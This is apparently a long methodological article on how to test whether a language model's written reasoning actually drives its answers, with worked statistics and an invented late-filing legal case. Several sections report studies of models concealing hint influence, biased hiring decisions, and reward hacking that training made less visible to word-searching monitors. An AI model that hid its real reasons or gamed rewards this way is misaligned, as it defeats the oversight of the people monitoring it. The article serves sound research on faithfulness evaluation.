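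The index can also miss an effect. The control damages the question and other text outside the reasoning. If this lowers the answer's probability as much as damaging the reasoning does, the index is zero, even when both effects are large. The patches are also a problem because they come from the same token positions in a shorter prompt. In that prompt, those positions hold different words, possibly including the answer, or lie beyond the end of the text.

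Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also report almost complete bypass on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But the only reasoning in those prompts was the sentence "Let's think step by step", so the model had nothing to bypass. Their results for school mathematics are more informative because the prompts contained worked solutions. For DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot model, the index was zero on five of the 20 problems and reached 0.87 on another.

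They warn that a low index at one layer need not mean bypass, since the model may have read the reasoning in an earlier layer and moved the information elsewhere. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results support this. Anyone who had patched Qwen3-4B only at layer 20 or above would have wrongly concluded that it did not use its reasoning steps.

### Moving reasoning into a run without it

The reverse experiment copies activity from the reasoning into a run where the model must answer immediately. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this with GSM8K problems in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They stored the activations for each token of a model's reasoning, then inserted them one at a time at the end of a prompt that asked only for the final number. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when answering immediately and 84.6% with reasoning. At least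 one insertion led to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those the model had got wrong with reasoning.

The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried every token at about half of the layers. This model's chains averaged 179 tokens on these problems, and a chain of that length allows nearly 3,000 attempts. Single patches succeeded 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports average success rates on a wider range of 25 tasks of 17% for the same model and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

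A patch may also succeed without carrying the solution. After many patches, the model wrote out new reasoning although it was told to give only a number. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution, but only 10.8% when it gave just an answer. Patches taken from early tokens and from verbs such as "find" worked better than those from the results of calculations. So in many cases, the patch seems to have prompted the model to start reasoning rather than given it a result.

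Two smaller findings fit this explanation. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still led to the right answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) used 32 word problems and found that activity from the reasoning for a *different* problem also moved the model towards the output it gives with reasoning, though less than activity from the same problem did.

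In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein transferred selected features of a model's internal activity, rather than all of it, from a run whose prompt included three worked examples to a run without them. This made the correct answer more probable in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

Transfer experiments show what effect the activity from the reasoning can have in a new run, but not whether the original answer depended on it. Similarly, a dictum can contain an argument strong enough to decide a case even though the court decided it on a different ground.

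### Removing shared concepts

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after reasoning. They find these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often treat these features as concepts. Wang and colleagues then remove the shared features from the run in which the model answers directly and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

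On LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, removing the shared features lowered the probability by an average of 0.64 for Qwen3-8B and 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the same number of random features that were active only in the direct run lowered it by 0.17 and 0.07. This suggests that the shared features matter more than others, especially in Qwen. For Llama, however, about 70% of the effect on these questions disappeared when the researchers left in place the features that were active on more than 90% of questions. Such features are unlikely to represent the reasoning about any particular question.

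The method also has a more basic limitation as a test of written steps, because it removes the features from a run that contains no written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues instead removed them after reasoning, the effects were similar, but the model could still have derived the features from the question, which appears in both runs. The results show that similar internal concepts support the answer with and without reasoning, but not that the model reached its answer through what it wrote.

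### Unlearning the facts in a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model's weights. They argue that deleting a fact from the text proves little if the model still knows it and can use it anyway. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Have the model answer a question with reasoning and without it, and keep the question only if the answers match.
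2. Divide the reasoning into sentences.
3. For each sentence, train a copy of the original model to make the content words in that sentence less probable.
4. Ask each copy the question again, without reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.

In the shop case, the experimenter would train the model to forget that the limit is two years and then ask whether the claim can proceed. If the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", the model's direct answer probably depended on its stored knowledge of the limit. The method would be little use for testing whether the answer depended on the filing date, because the model can read that date in the question.

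Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four sets of questions. Unlearning reduced the probability of the targeted sentences by 19% to 72%, depending on the model and the questions, while scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed. They counted a chain of thought as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changed the answer. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning found more faithful chains than inserting a mistake into the text did. On science questions, 40% of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's chains counted as faithful under unlearning and 16% under inserted mistakes. These results suggest that text tests may understate faithfulness, the opposite of what Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane concluded.

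Some of these changes may be side effects of the training. For the same Llama model on StrategyQA, unlearning one step also changed about 4% of the answers to other questions in the set. The chains had roughly five steps each, so if these side effects were independent, about 20% of chains would pass by chance, compared with the reported rate of 31%. The problem is much smaller elsewhere, such as for the Phi-3 model on science questions, where the same calculation gives less than 3%, compared with a reported rate of 39%.

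If unlearning does not change the answer, the result is also hard to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed or the model may have reached the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore describe their score as a lower bound, though side effects could inflate it. Even a clear positive result concerns knowledge that the model used when answering directly. It makes the stated reason more credible, but it does not show that the written sentence affected the answer in the original run.

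### When the tests disagree

Disagreement between these methods is normal. In a small comparison using Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, Wang and colleagues found that their measure had a correlation of only about 0.10 with tests that edit the text and 0.25 with unlearning. They point out that the methods measure different things, and that nobody has an independent record of a model's true reasoning to check them against. Taking a majority vote among the methods would therefore be a mistake. Of the internal tests, patching a written step comes closest to measuring what a text edit measures, so it is the most useful comparison.

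If editing the text changes the answer but the patch does not, the experimenter can patch the corresponding fact in the prompt. If that also leaves the answer unchanged, patching does not work well enough on this question to show whether the model used the step. If patching the fact changes the answer, but patching the step does not at any layer tried, the model probably did not use the step to reach its original answer. The experimenter can still report that the answer is sensitive to the text, but should not claim that the model relied on the step.

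If the patch changes the answer but the text edit does not, the model may have corrected the edit. The patch is then better evidence about the original run if the answer moved to the predicted target and the random-position control did not produce the same change.

If neither changes the answer, the step may have played no part in producing it, or another reason may have been enough on its own, as in the builder's case. To detect a second reason, the experimenter has to patch both reasons at the same time.

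Testing every step at every layer takes a lot of computation. Attribution patching requires less because it estimates the effect of each patch from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends using it to find promising candidates and then confirming them with real patches.

### Working without the weights

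Someone who can only send text to a commercial model cannot patch its activations, remove its features or train it to forget a fact. Running these tests on an open model is a poor substitute, since patching rates differed even between two models in the Qwen3 family (77% and 55%).

Some of the safeguards still apply. An experimenter can write lookup problems with nonsense names so that the model can't answer from memory. They can then edit a step and count only answers that match the predicted target, which separates the intended effect from general disruption. The result still shows only that the answer is sensitive to the edit.

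Researchers can also check a text test on cases where the reason for the answer is known. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave one version of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another the false fact that she is a lawyer, then asked both whether she is a singer. Both versions should answer "No", but for different reasons. For the first version, a good test should rate the explanation "she is a researcher" as more faithful than "she is a lawyer". In their main experiments, they planted the false facts through the prompt, which requires no access to the model's weights.

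All seven tests the researchers examined, including truncation and added mistakes, often did no better than chance. Tests with graded scores did better than yes-or-no tests, which is a reason to record probabilities where the company reveals them. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the tests might perform differently on a model's own reasoning. The planted fact may also fail to displace what the model has already learned. Even so, there is little basis for trusting a test to find an unknown reason if it cannot find one the experimenter planted.

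## Influences the reasoning never mentions

The inversion test deletes or reverses a sentence that the model wrote, so it cannot test an influence on the answer that the model never wrote down.

Suppose the court in the shop case may accept a late claim if the customer had a good reason for the delay. The model reads that the customer was rude to the staff, writes several sentences about why the delay was unreasonable, and answers "No". Reversing one of those sentences may well change the answer, and the test then correctly shows that the answer depends on that sentence. But the experimenter still doesn't know whether the model would have excused the same delay if the customer had been polite.

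### Why the gap matters less in law

A judge who dismisses a customer's claim out of dislike but writes only about the time limit causes little trouble for Wambaugh's test. Later courts can follow only the written reasons, so the next judge has to apply the time limit to the next customer, whatever the first judge's motive. The losing customer has a grievance, but the law deals with biased judges through appeals and disqualification rather than precedent.

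A model's written reasoning does not bind its next answer, and whatever influenced the first answer can influence the next one too. Anyone who wants to predict how the model will treat the next customer therefore needs to know about the influence the reasoning doesn't mention.

### Hints that change the answer

Miles Turpin and colleagues devised the standard experiment on this problem in 2023. As Barez and colleagues recount, they arranged the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. Both models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the design. They plant an influence, check that the answer moves towards it, and look for a mention of it in the reasoning.

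In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an answer in the question's metadata and a suggestion that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning isn't necessarily complete. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Young summarises these results in *Lie to Me* (2026).

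Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used a cosine of 0.8 and arrived at 4. An analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced the 0.8 because that value led to 4. Changing the 0.8 might well change the answer, but it would not show that the number came from the hint.

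### From 39% to 95%

How often a model is found to mention hints depends heavily on the method used to judge its reasoning. Young tested twelve open models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young used three methods to judge the same 10,276 runs, in all of which the model had switched to the hinted answer. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1, with the 2025 figure for comparison.

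| How the evaluation decided | Runs that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' 2025 evaluation | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 74.8% |
| A program searched for set phrases | 91.6% |
| The same program, with three language models judging the rest | 94.8% |

The 2025 evaluation used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the gap between 39% and 95% has several possible causes. The other three figures come from identical text but still differ by up to 20 percentage points. The method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve when the program and the three models judged together, but seventh when Sonnet was the judge.

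The disagreement was greatest for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree. The program and its three judges counted 97.3% of those runs as acknowledging the hint, while Sonnet counted 53.9%. A model might write "The professor suggests B, but I will work it out myself" and then choose B. This mentions the hint, but a reader could reasonably doubt that it presents the professor's view as a reason. Young does not claim that any of the methods is the correct one. Sonnet's question was more useful, but no judge can establish what caused an answer by reading the reasoning alone.

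The result also depends on which text the judge reads. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' extended reasoning and about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Brevity is a simpler explanation, because a final answer usually omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a judge who can see only a commercial model's final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

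An omission doesn't prove that the reasoning was a sham, since no explanation can include everything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* tested this idea by having models answer each hinted question 128 times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a small Gemma model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. Two Llama models stayed below 50%, and for hints in metadata or visual marks, more tries made little difference for any of the three. The paper concludes that many omissions are abbreviations. But one mention in 16 tries doesn't show that the hint affected the answer the same way in the other 15. The language model used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

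### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

If a model doesn't mention a hint, the hint may have bypassed the reasoning or worked through it. Macar and colleagues investigated the second possibility by transplanting reasoning from one prompt to another. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. A typical hint was that a professor thought the answer was B, where B was wrong. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint, and then did the following:

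1. Cut the chain after the first sentence.
2. Put that sentence after the same question, with the hint removed.
3. Have the model continue 100 times, and count how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

The second prompt contains no hint, so any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model also didn't immediately reject the reasoning, which it might have done if the hint had produced obvious nonsense. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and argue that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

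A test that edits one step at a time is likely to miss an influence spread across many sentences. Suppose that 30 transplanted sentences raise the share of hinted answers from 20% to 80%, an average of two percentage points per sentence. With 100 runs of each version and rates near 50%, chance alone typically moves the difference between versions by about seven points. An experimenter who deleted the sentences one by one would probably conclude that none of them mattered, although together they changed most of the answers. Moving or replacing whole blocks of text is more likely to reveal the effect.

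The gradual rise is weaker evidence about the hint itself, because the researchers selected chains that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint and 30% with it. Two-thirds as many runs would then end in B without the hint. Reasoning that leads to B will generally make B more likely as it goes on, whatever started it. Transplanting unhinted chains that ended in B would show how much of the rise occurs without a hint. This objection applies less to the result for "Wait" because that result comes from all the chains, not just the selected ones.

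### Names on a résumé

Macar and colleagues also studied an influence that occurs outside experiments. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level IT job. The résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Earlier research had found that such names affect models' hiring decisions, but models almost never mention race or gender as a reason.

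The researchers used eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run. They collected 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and name, and had the model continue once from every sentence. One continuation is little evidence of a sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences and measured how the rate of "yes" changed after each kind. Describing the candidate as overqualified made an interview less likely. Mentioning a strength unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often did too.

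They then compared the reasoning about Black women with the reasoning about white men, the two groups whose results differed most in earlier work. Sentences that made an interview more likely appeared somewhat more often for Black women. The correlation was a modest 0.25, but its direction matched the bias in the decisions. Editing a sentence about overqualification could correctly show that it counted against a candidate, but not that the model was more likely to write it for one name than for another.

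A further analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which kinds of sentence appeared. This figure is less reliable because it comes from a regression rather than from altering the text. Macar and colleagues point out that "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect, since the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. If the regression included such sentences, it would overstate their influence. The result was also statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

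### Training on the written reasoning

Training can make unmentioned influences more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates how training affects a model's written reasoning, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small training run that did not contribute to any production model and looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended.

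Over the course of training, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring the model by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

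This leaves fewer sentences for the inversion test to edit. Early in training, an experimenter could have deleted the sentence proposing the shortcut in about 89% of cases and checked whether the model still took the shortcut. By the end, such a sentence appeared in about 64% of cases. These sentences could also become rarer if a developer used the test to find the sentences behind bad decisions and then trained the model not to write them. Avoiding such pressure would not fully solve the problem, because the models that learned to exploit hints in the 2025 experiments rarely mentioned them either.

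### Changing the question instead

An experimenter who suspects an influence that the reasoning doesn't mention can change the question and let the model write new reasoning. In the shop case, the experimenter would describe the customer as polite and compare how often the model answers "No" to each version. This comparison works whether or not the model mentions the customer's manners.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) biases the model in both directions and looks for cases where the answer shifts to match each time, which helps exclude answers the model would have given anyway. The paper then sorts the reasoning by whether it relies on the bias, mentions but dismisses it, or leaves it out. In some cases, the reasoning accurately supported the correct answer, but the model then gave a different one. Editing the argument in such a case may have little effect,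 because the final answer did not follow from it.

The method also works without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things, then reversed the comparison. When asked whether one film came out later than another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "Yes" in all 25 runs. With the films swapped, it answered "Yes" in 23 of 25. It did not know the release date of one of the films, and gave different dates for it to fit its answers.

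Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model usually settles on "Yes" first and then finds facts to support it. They acknowledge that the wording of the question might instead affect which date the model recalls, and that date then determines the answer. Changing the question shows that something other than the facts influenced the answer, but not whether it did so by changing the date the model wrote.

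Combining the two tests can separate these possibilities. Let *q* be the question with a polite customer and *q′* the same question with a rude one. The experimenter has the model write reasoning for each, *r* and *r′*, and then tries every combination of question and reasoning. In this invented example, each percentage is an average over many pairs of chains:

| Customer in the question | Reasoning written for | Runs that answer "No" |
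|---|---|---|
| Polite (*q*) | Polite customer (*r*) | 40% |
| Rude (*q′*) | Polite customer (*r*) | 50% |
| Polite (*q*) | Rude customer (*r′*) | 70% |
| Rude (*q′*) | Rude customer (*r′*) | 80% |

Rudeness raises the rate of "No" by 0.40 in total. The *direct effect* is what remains when the reasoning stays the same:

direct effect = P(*a* | *q′*, *r*) − P(*a* | *q*, *r*) = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

The *indirect effect* is what the reasoning carries by itself:

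indirect effect = P(*a* | *q*, *r′*) − P(*a* | *q*, *r*) = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

Most of the influence therefore passes through the text, even if the text never mentions rudeness. The experimenter can then return to the inversion test and edit *r′* to find which sentences carry the influence. It is better to edit sentences in blocks, in case the effect builds up gradually. If the direct effect had been 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.10, editing the reasoning would have been a poor way to find the cause.

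The two effects need not add up to the total. If the rude customer and the altered reasoning were each enough to produce "No", as either ground was in the builder's case, each effect could equal the total. As with other edits, any statement of the answer has to be removed from the reasoning first. The exchange also works best when the reasoning does not mention the changed detail, since a sentence about rudeness would contradict a question that describes the customer as polite.

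*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measured both effects for hints that the reasoning apparently left out. With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was above chance for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata gave the answer outright, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a visual mark beside the answers. These results support the idea that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the text of the reasoning, though some of the chains may have mentioned the hint, since the paper's judge missed many mentions.

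Changing the question is also limited, because the experimenter has to think of the influence first. Someone who never suspects that manners matter will not write the version with the polite customer. Other unmentioned causes are not in the question at all. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. No detail of the question accounts for the lookup table, so researchers had to examine the model's internal activity to find it.

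## Running the test and reporting a verdict

Each kind of edit can mislead in its own way, so a verdict on a step should rest on several edits, along with controls that run the same procedure with nothing relevant changed. No standards body appears to have published instructions for editing a model's reasoning. The nearest official guidance is *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on draft guidance that the US standards agency, NIST, opened for comment in January 2026 with the notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Best Practice* mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out how to interpret the results, but its advice on running and recording tests still applies here. Research papers offer guidance on controls and sample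 sizes.

### The protocol

The procedure tests one step of one chain of thought. The experimenter runs each version of the text many times.

1. Ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. Choose a chain of thought that ends in the usual answer, then have the model continue from just after the step in two separate batches. The batches should differ only by chance.
2. Ask for the answer with no reasoning, to find out how much the reasoning contributes.
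3. Frame the step. Write down its exact wording, the claim under test, the replacement, and the answer that the replacement implies.
4. Delete the step, let the model write the rest, and count the answers.
5. Reverse the step and do the same.
6. Run two control edits: a harmless paraphrase of the step, and the removal of an irrelevant sentence of similar length.
7. Read the continuations. Count the runs in which the deleted content returns and the runs in which the model rejects the reversal.
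8. Delete groups of steps that support the same point. Keep the other steps fixed and ask for an immediate answer, so that the model can't write the missing content again.
9. Change the question and let the model write new reasoning. Alter a fact that should decide the case, then separately alter a detail that should make no difference.
10. If the weights are available, patch the step's activations. Also patch a random position and a fact that the model needs.

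It is best to decide on the edits, controls and number of runs before collecting results. The network recommends this kind of preregistration and also suggests a small trial run to catch faults in the program.

The second item needs care because the result depends on the prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the whole chain with "... So the best answer is:" but leaves the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples, which the paper notes probably makes the task easier than removing it there too. Basu and Chakraborty tried three wordings of a direct question and got an implausible 0% for Kimi-K2.5 on film reviews with all three, so reading the replies is still necessary after trying several wordings.

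For the third item, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) offer useful rules in *Position, Not Provenance*. They edited the reasoning of two models that answer questions about medical scans, keeping an edit only if it changed exactly one clinical detail, contradicted the original and implied a different answer. They then counted how often the model gave the answer the edit implied.

These rules exclude the most literal reversal in the shop case, "The limit is not two years," because the limit could then be one year or six, so the sentence implies no particular answer. "There is no time limit" does imply one. The step should also come before the answer has settled. Bogdan and colleagues left out sentences that came after the point where more than 98% of reruns gave the same answer.

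### Why the controls need controls

An edit that changes a sentence's meaning also changes its wording, and the wording alone may change the model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The 14.9% would look like evidence of gender bias without the paraphrase result for comparison.

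Rerunning the unedited text isn't enough to rule this out. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than reruns of the same prompt did, but 12 of those 14 didn't show significantly more change than a paraphrase did. These experiments edited questions rather than reasoning, but the same problem arises when you edit a reasoning step.

The paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit under test. For one medical decision, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens changed the answer 6% of the time, while those that changed 60% of the tokens changed it 14% of the time. Comparing a heavy reversal with a light paraphrase would therefore overstate the reversal's effect.

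A paraphrase may also make a model's answers worse. Bhowal and colleagues' paraphrases changed only 1.7% of one model's answers and 2.8% of the other's. But in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026), paraphrasing earlier reasoning at nearly the same length reduced successes from 68 to 59 out of 69. It is therefore worth trying two or three paraphrases and checking that each keeps the original's meaning and expressions of doubt. If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, the comparison becomes too strict, and the test may miss a real effect of the step.

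Removing an irrelevant sentence controls for the effect of shortening the text. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) uses a similar control for documents supplied to a model. It compares each meaningful edit with a sham edit matched for length and position. Deleting unhelpful passages had an effect 0.10 greater than that of the sham edit, so the improvement did not come only from shortening the prompt.

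The experimenter also needs an edit that should obviously change the answer, to show that the procedure can detect an effect. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer changed 87% of the time for one model and 96% for another. In the shop case, the experimenter can run this check by changing the filing year in the question to 2022.

### The late filing, worked through

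Suppose the question gives both dates and describes the customer as rude, and the model writes five steps before answering "No":

- The fall happened on 3 March 2021.
- The customer filed on 10 August 2023.
- The customer fell beside the tills.
- The limit is two years.
- More than two years had passed.

The experimenter tests the fourth step. All the figures in this example are invented, and each version has 100 runs.

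| Version | Runs that answer "No" |
|---|---|
| *The model writes all its reasoning* | |
| Original question | 96 |
| Filing year in the question changed to 2022 | 5 |
| Customer described as polite | 95 |
| *No reasoning* | 62 |
| *The model continues after the fourth step* | |
| Original text | 96 |
| Original text, second batch | 95 |
| Step paraphrased: "Claimants have 24 months to file" | 94 |
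| Sentence about the tills removed | 95 |
| Step deleted | 90 |
| Step reversed: "There is no time limit" | 21 |
| *Later text kept, immediate answer* | |
| All five steps | 97 |
| Fourth step deleted | 94 |
| Fifth step deleted | 93 |
| Fourth and fifth steps deleted | 64 |

The answer is stable, and the reasoning raises the rate of "No" from 62% to 96%. Reversing the step lowers that rate by 75 percentage points, while paraphrasing the step lowers it by only 2. The model therefore responds to the sentence's claim about the limit, not just to a change in wording.

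Deleting the step lowers the rate by only 6 points. In the continuations, the model restated the two-year limit in 84 of the 100 runs and answered "No" in 82 of those. It answered "No" in 8 of the other 16. Those 16 runs suggest that the limit matters, but they are not a fair sample, because they include only runs in which the model did not restate the limit.

A better comparison is how often the model states the limit later when the step is left in place. If the model repeats the limit in 88 of 100 runs with the original step and states it in 84 of 100 without the step, the step raises that rate by only 4 points, and the model would usually have stated the limit anyway. Bogdan and colleagues use a similar subtraction to measure how one sentence affects another.

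The versions that require an immediate answer prevent this repair. Deleting either sentence alone has little effect, but deleting both lowers the rate to 64%, close to the rate without reasoning. The two sentences express the same ground rather than two independent ones, because "more than two years had passed" hints at the limit that the previous sentence states.

Changing the filing year in the question has the expected effect. Describing the customer as polite changes the rate of "No" by one point, with a 95% interval from about −5 to 7. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. Here, the customer's rudeness could still be raising that rate by as much as 7 points.

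For the internal check, the experimenter takes activations from a run whose fourth step contains "six years" and copies them into the original run. Suppose the model then answers "Yes" in 58 of 100 runs, compared with 6 of 100 after a patch at a random position. The random-position control is essential because there are only two possible answers, so a patch that merely disrupts the model can also produce "Yes".

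A fair verdict would be: "In this chain of thought, the answer probably depended on the two-year limit. Reversing the sentence that states the limit reduced the number of 'No' answers from 96 to 21 in 100 runs, while paraphrasing it reduced the number only to 94. Patching the sentence had a similar but smaller effect. When we deleted the sentence, the model usually restored the limit." An experimenter without access to the model's weights would have to drop the claim about patching and say only that the answer was sensitive to the sentence.

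### How many runs

The 6-point drop after deletion could be due to chance. For two batches of runs with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. If we repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true difference. For 96 and 90 runs out of 100, the calculation is

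0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.000384 + 0.0009) = 0.06 ± 0.07

The interval runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points, so deletion may have had no effect or twice the effect observed. With 1,000 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 4 to 8 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Ten times as many runs make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

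The formula is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated model tests and found that nominal 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 observations. If all 100 runs give the same answer, the formula produces an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known exactly. In that case, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from about 96% to 100%. For a difference between two rates, they recommend a Bayesian calculation, which gives nearly the same range as the formula when the rates are 96 and 90 out of 100.

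Another popular method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against using it to calculate intervals from fewer than 100 observations. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15.

The experimenter can also work out the number of runs in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a sample-size formula for comparing models, and *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that performs such calculations. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, a standard approximation is

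*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 96% to 90% takes about 280 runs of each version. Detecting a 6-point difference between rates near 50% takes almost 1,100, because answers vary more at those rates. The 75-point effect of reversal would show up clearly with far fewer than 100 runs.

Running the same question more times gives no information about other questions. An experimenter who runs 50 questions 100 times each does not have 5,000 independent observations, because runs of the same question resemble one another. For a claim about a model in general, the calculation should use the question as its unit, much as Kaplan treats several paraphrases of one question as a single unit, so adding questions usually helps more than adding runs.

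### Testing every step

Testing many steps creates a further problem. At the 5% level, a step with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. If an experimenter tests 20 such steps, the expected number of false alarms is 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The 20 tests often share one batch of unedited runs. If that batch contains unusually many "No" answers by chance, every step will look more important than it is. The expected number of false alarms is still one, but they tend to occur together.

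Holm's method uses *p*-values to correct for the number of tests. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the step had no effect. For 20 tests, the experimenter sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. With 280 runs of each version, a fall from 96% to 90% has a *p*-value of about 0.005. That is convincing if the experimenter tested only one step, but not if it is the strongest result of 20, where the threshold is 0.0025.

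The correction has to include every test the experimenter ran, so *evalci* applies it to all the comparisons rather than only those someone might prefer to report.

When runs are expensive, it makes sense to screen all 20 steps with 100 runs each, then retest the most promising steps with fresh runs. The final estimate should use only the fresh runs, because steps that stand out in the first round do so partly by chance.

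### From results to a verdict

In this table, a "change" means one that is clearly larger than the changes under the control edits.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion | What not to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No change under any edit | Any effect was too small to detect. State the largest effect that the intervals allow. | That the model ignored its reasoning. It may have repaired the edit or had another sufficient reason. |
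| Change under reversal only | The answer responds to a contrary statement at this point. | That the original sentence helped to produce the original answer. |
| Change under joint deletion only | The answer depends on the group, and the model can do without either step alone. | That the steps are idle, that they are independent reasons, or that the model used a particular one. |
| Change under text edits but not patching | The answer is sensitive to the text. | That the original answer relied on the step. If patching a fact the model needs also fails, the experimenter can't conclude that it did *not* rely on the step either. |
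| Change under deletion and reversal | The content of the step probably mattered in this run. | That the reasoning as a whole is faithful, or that the step matters in other runs. |
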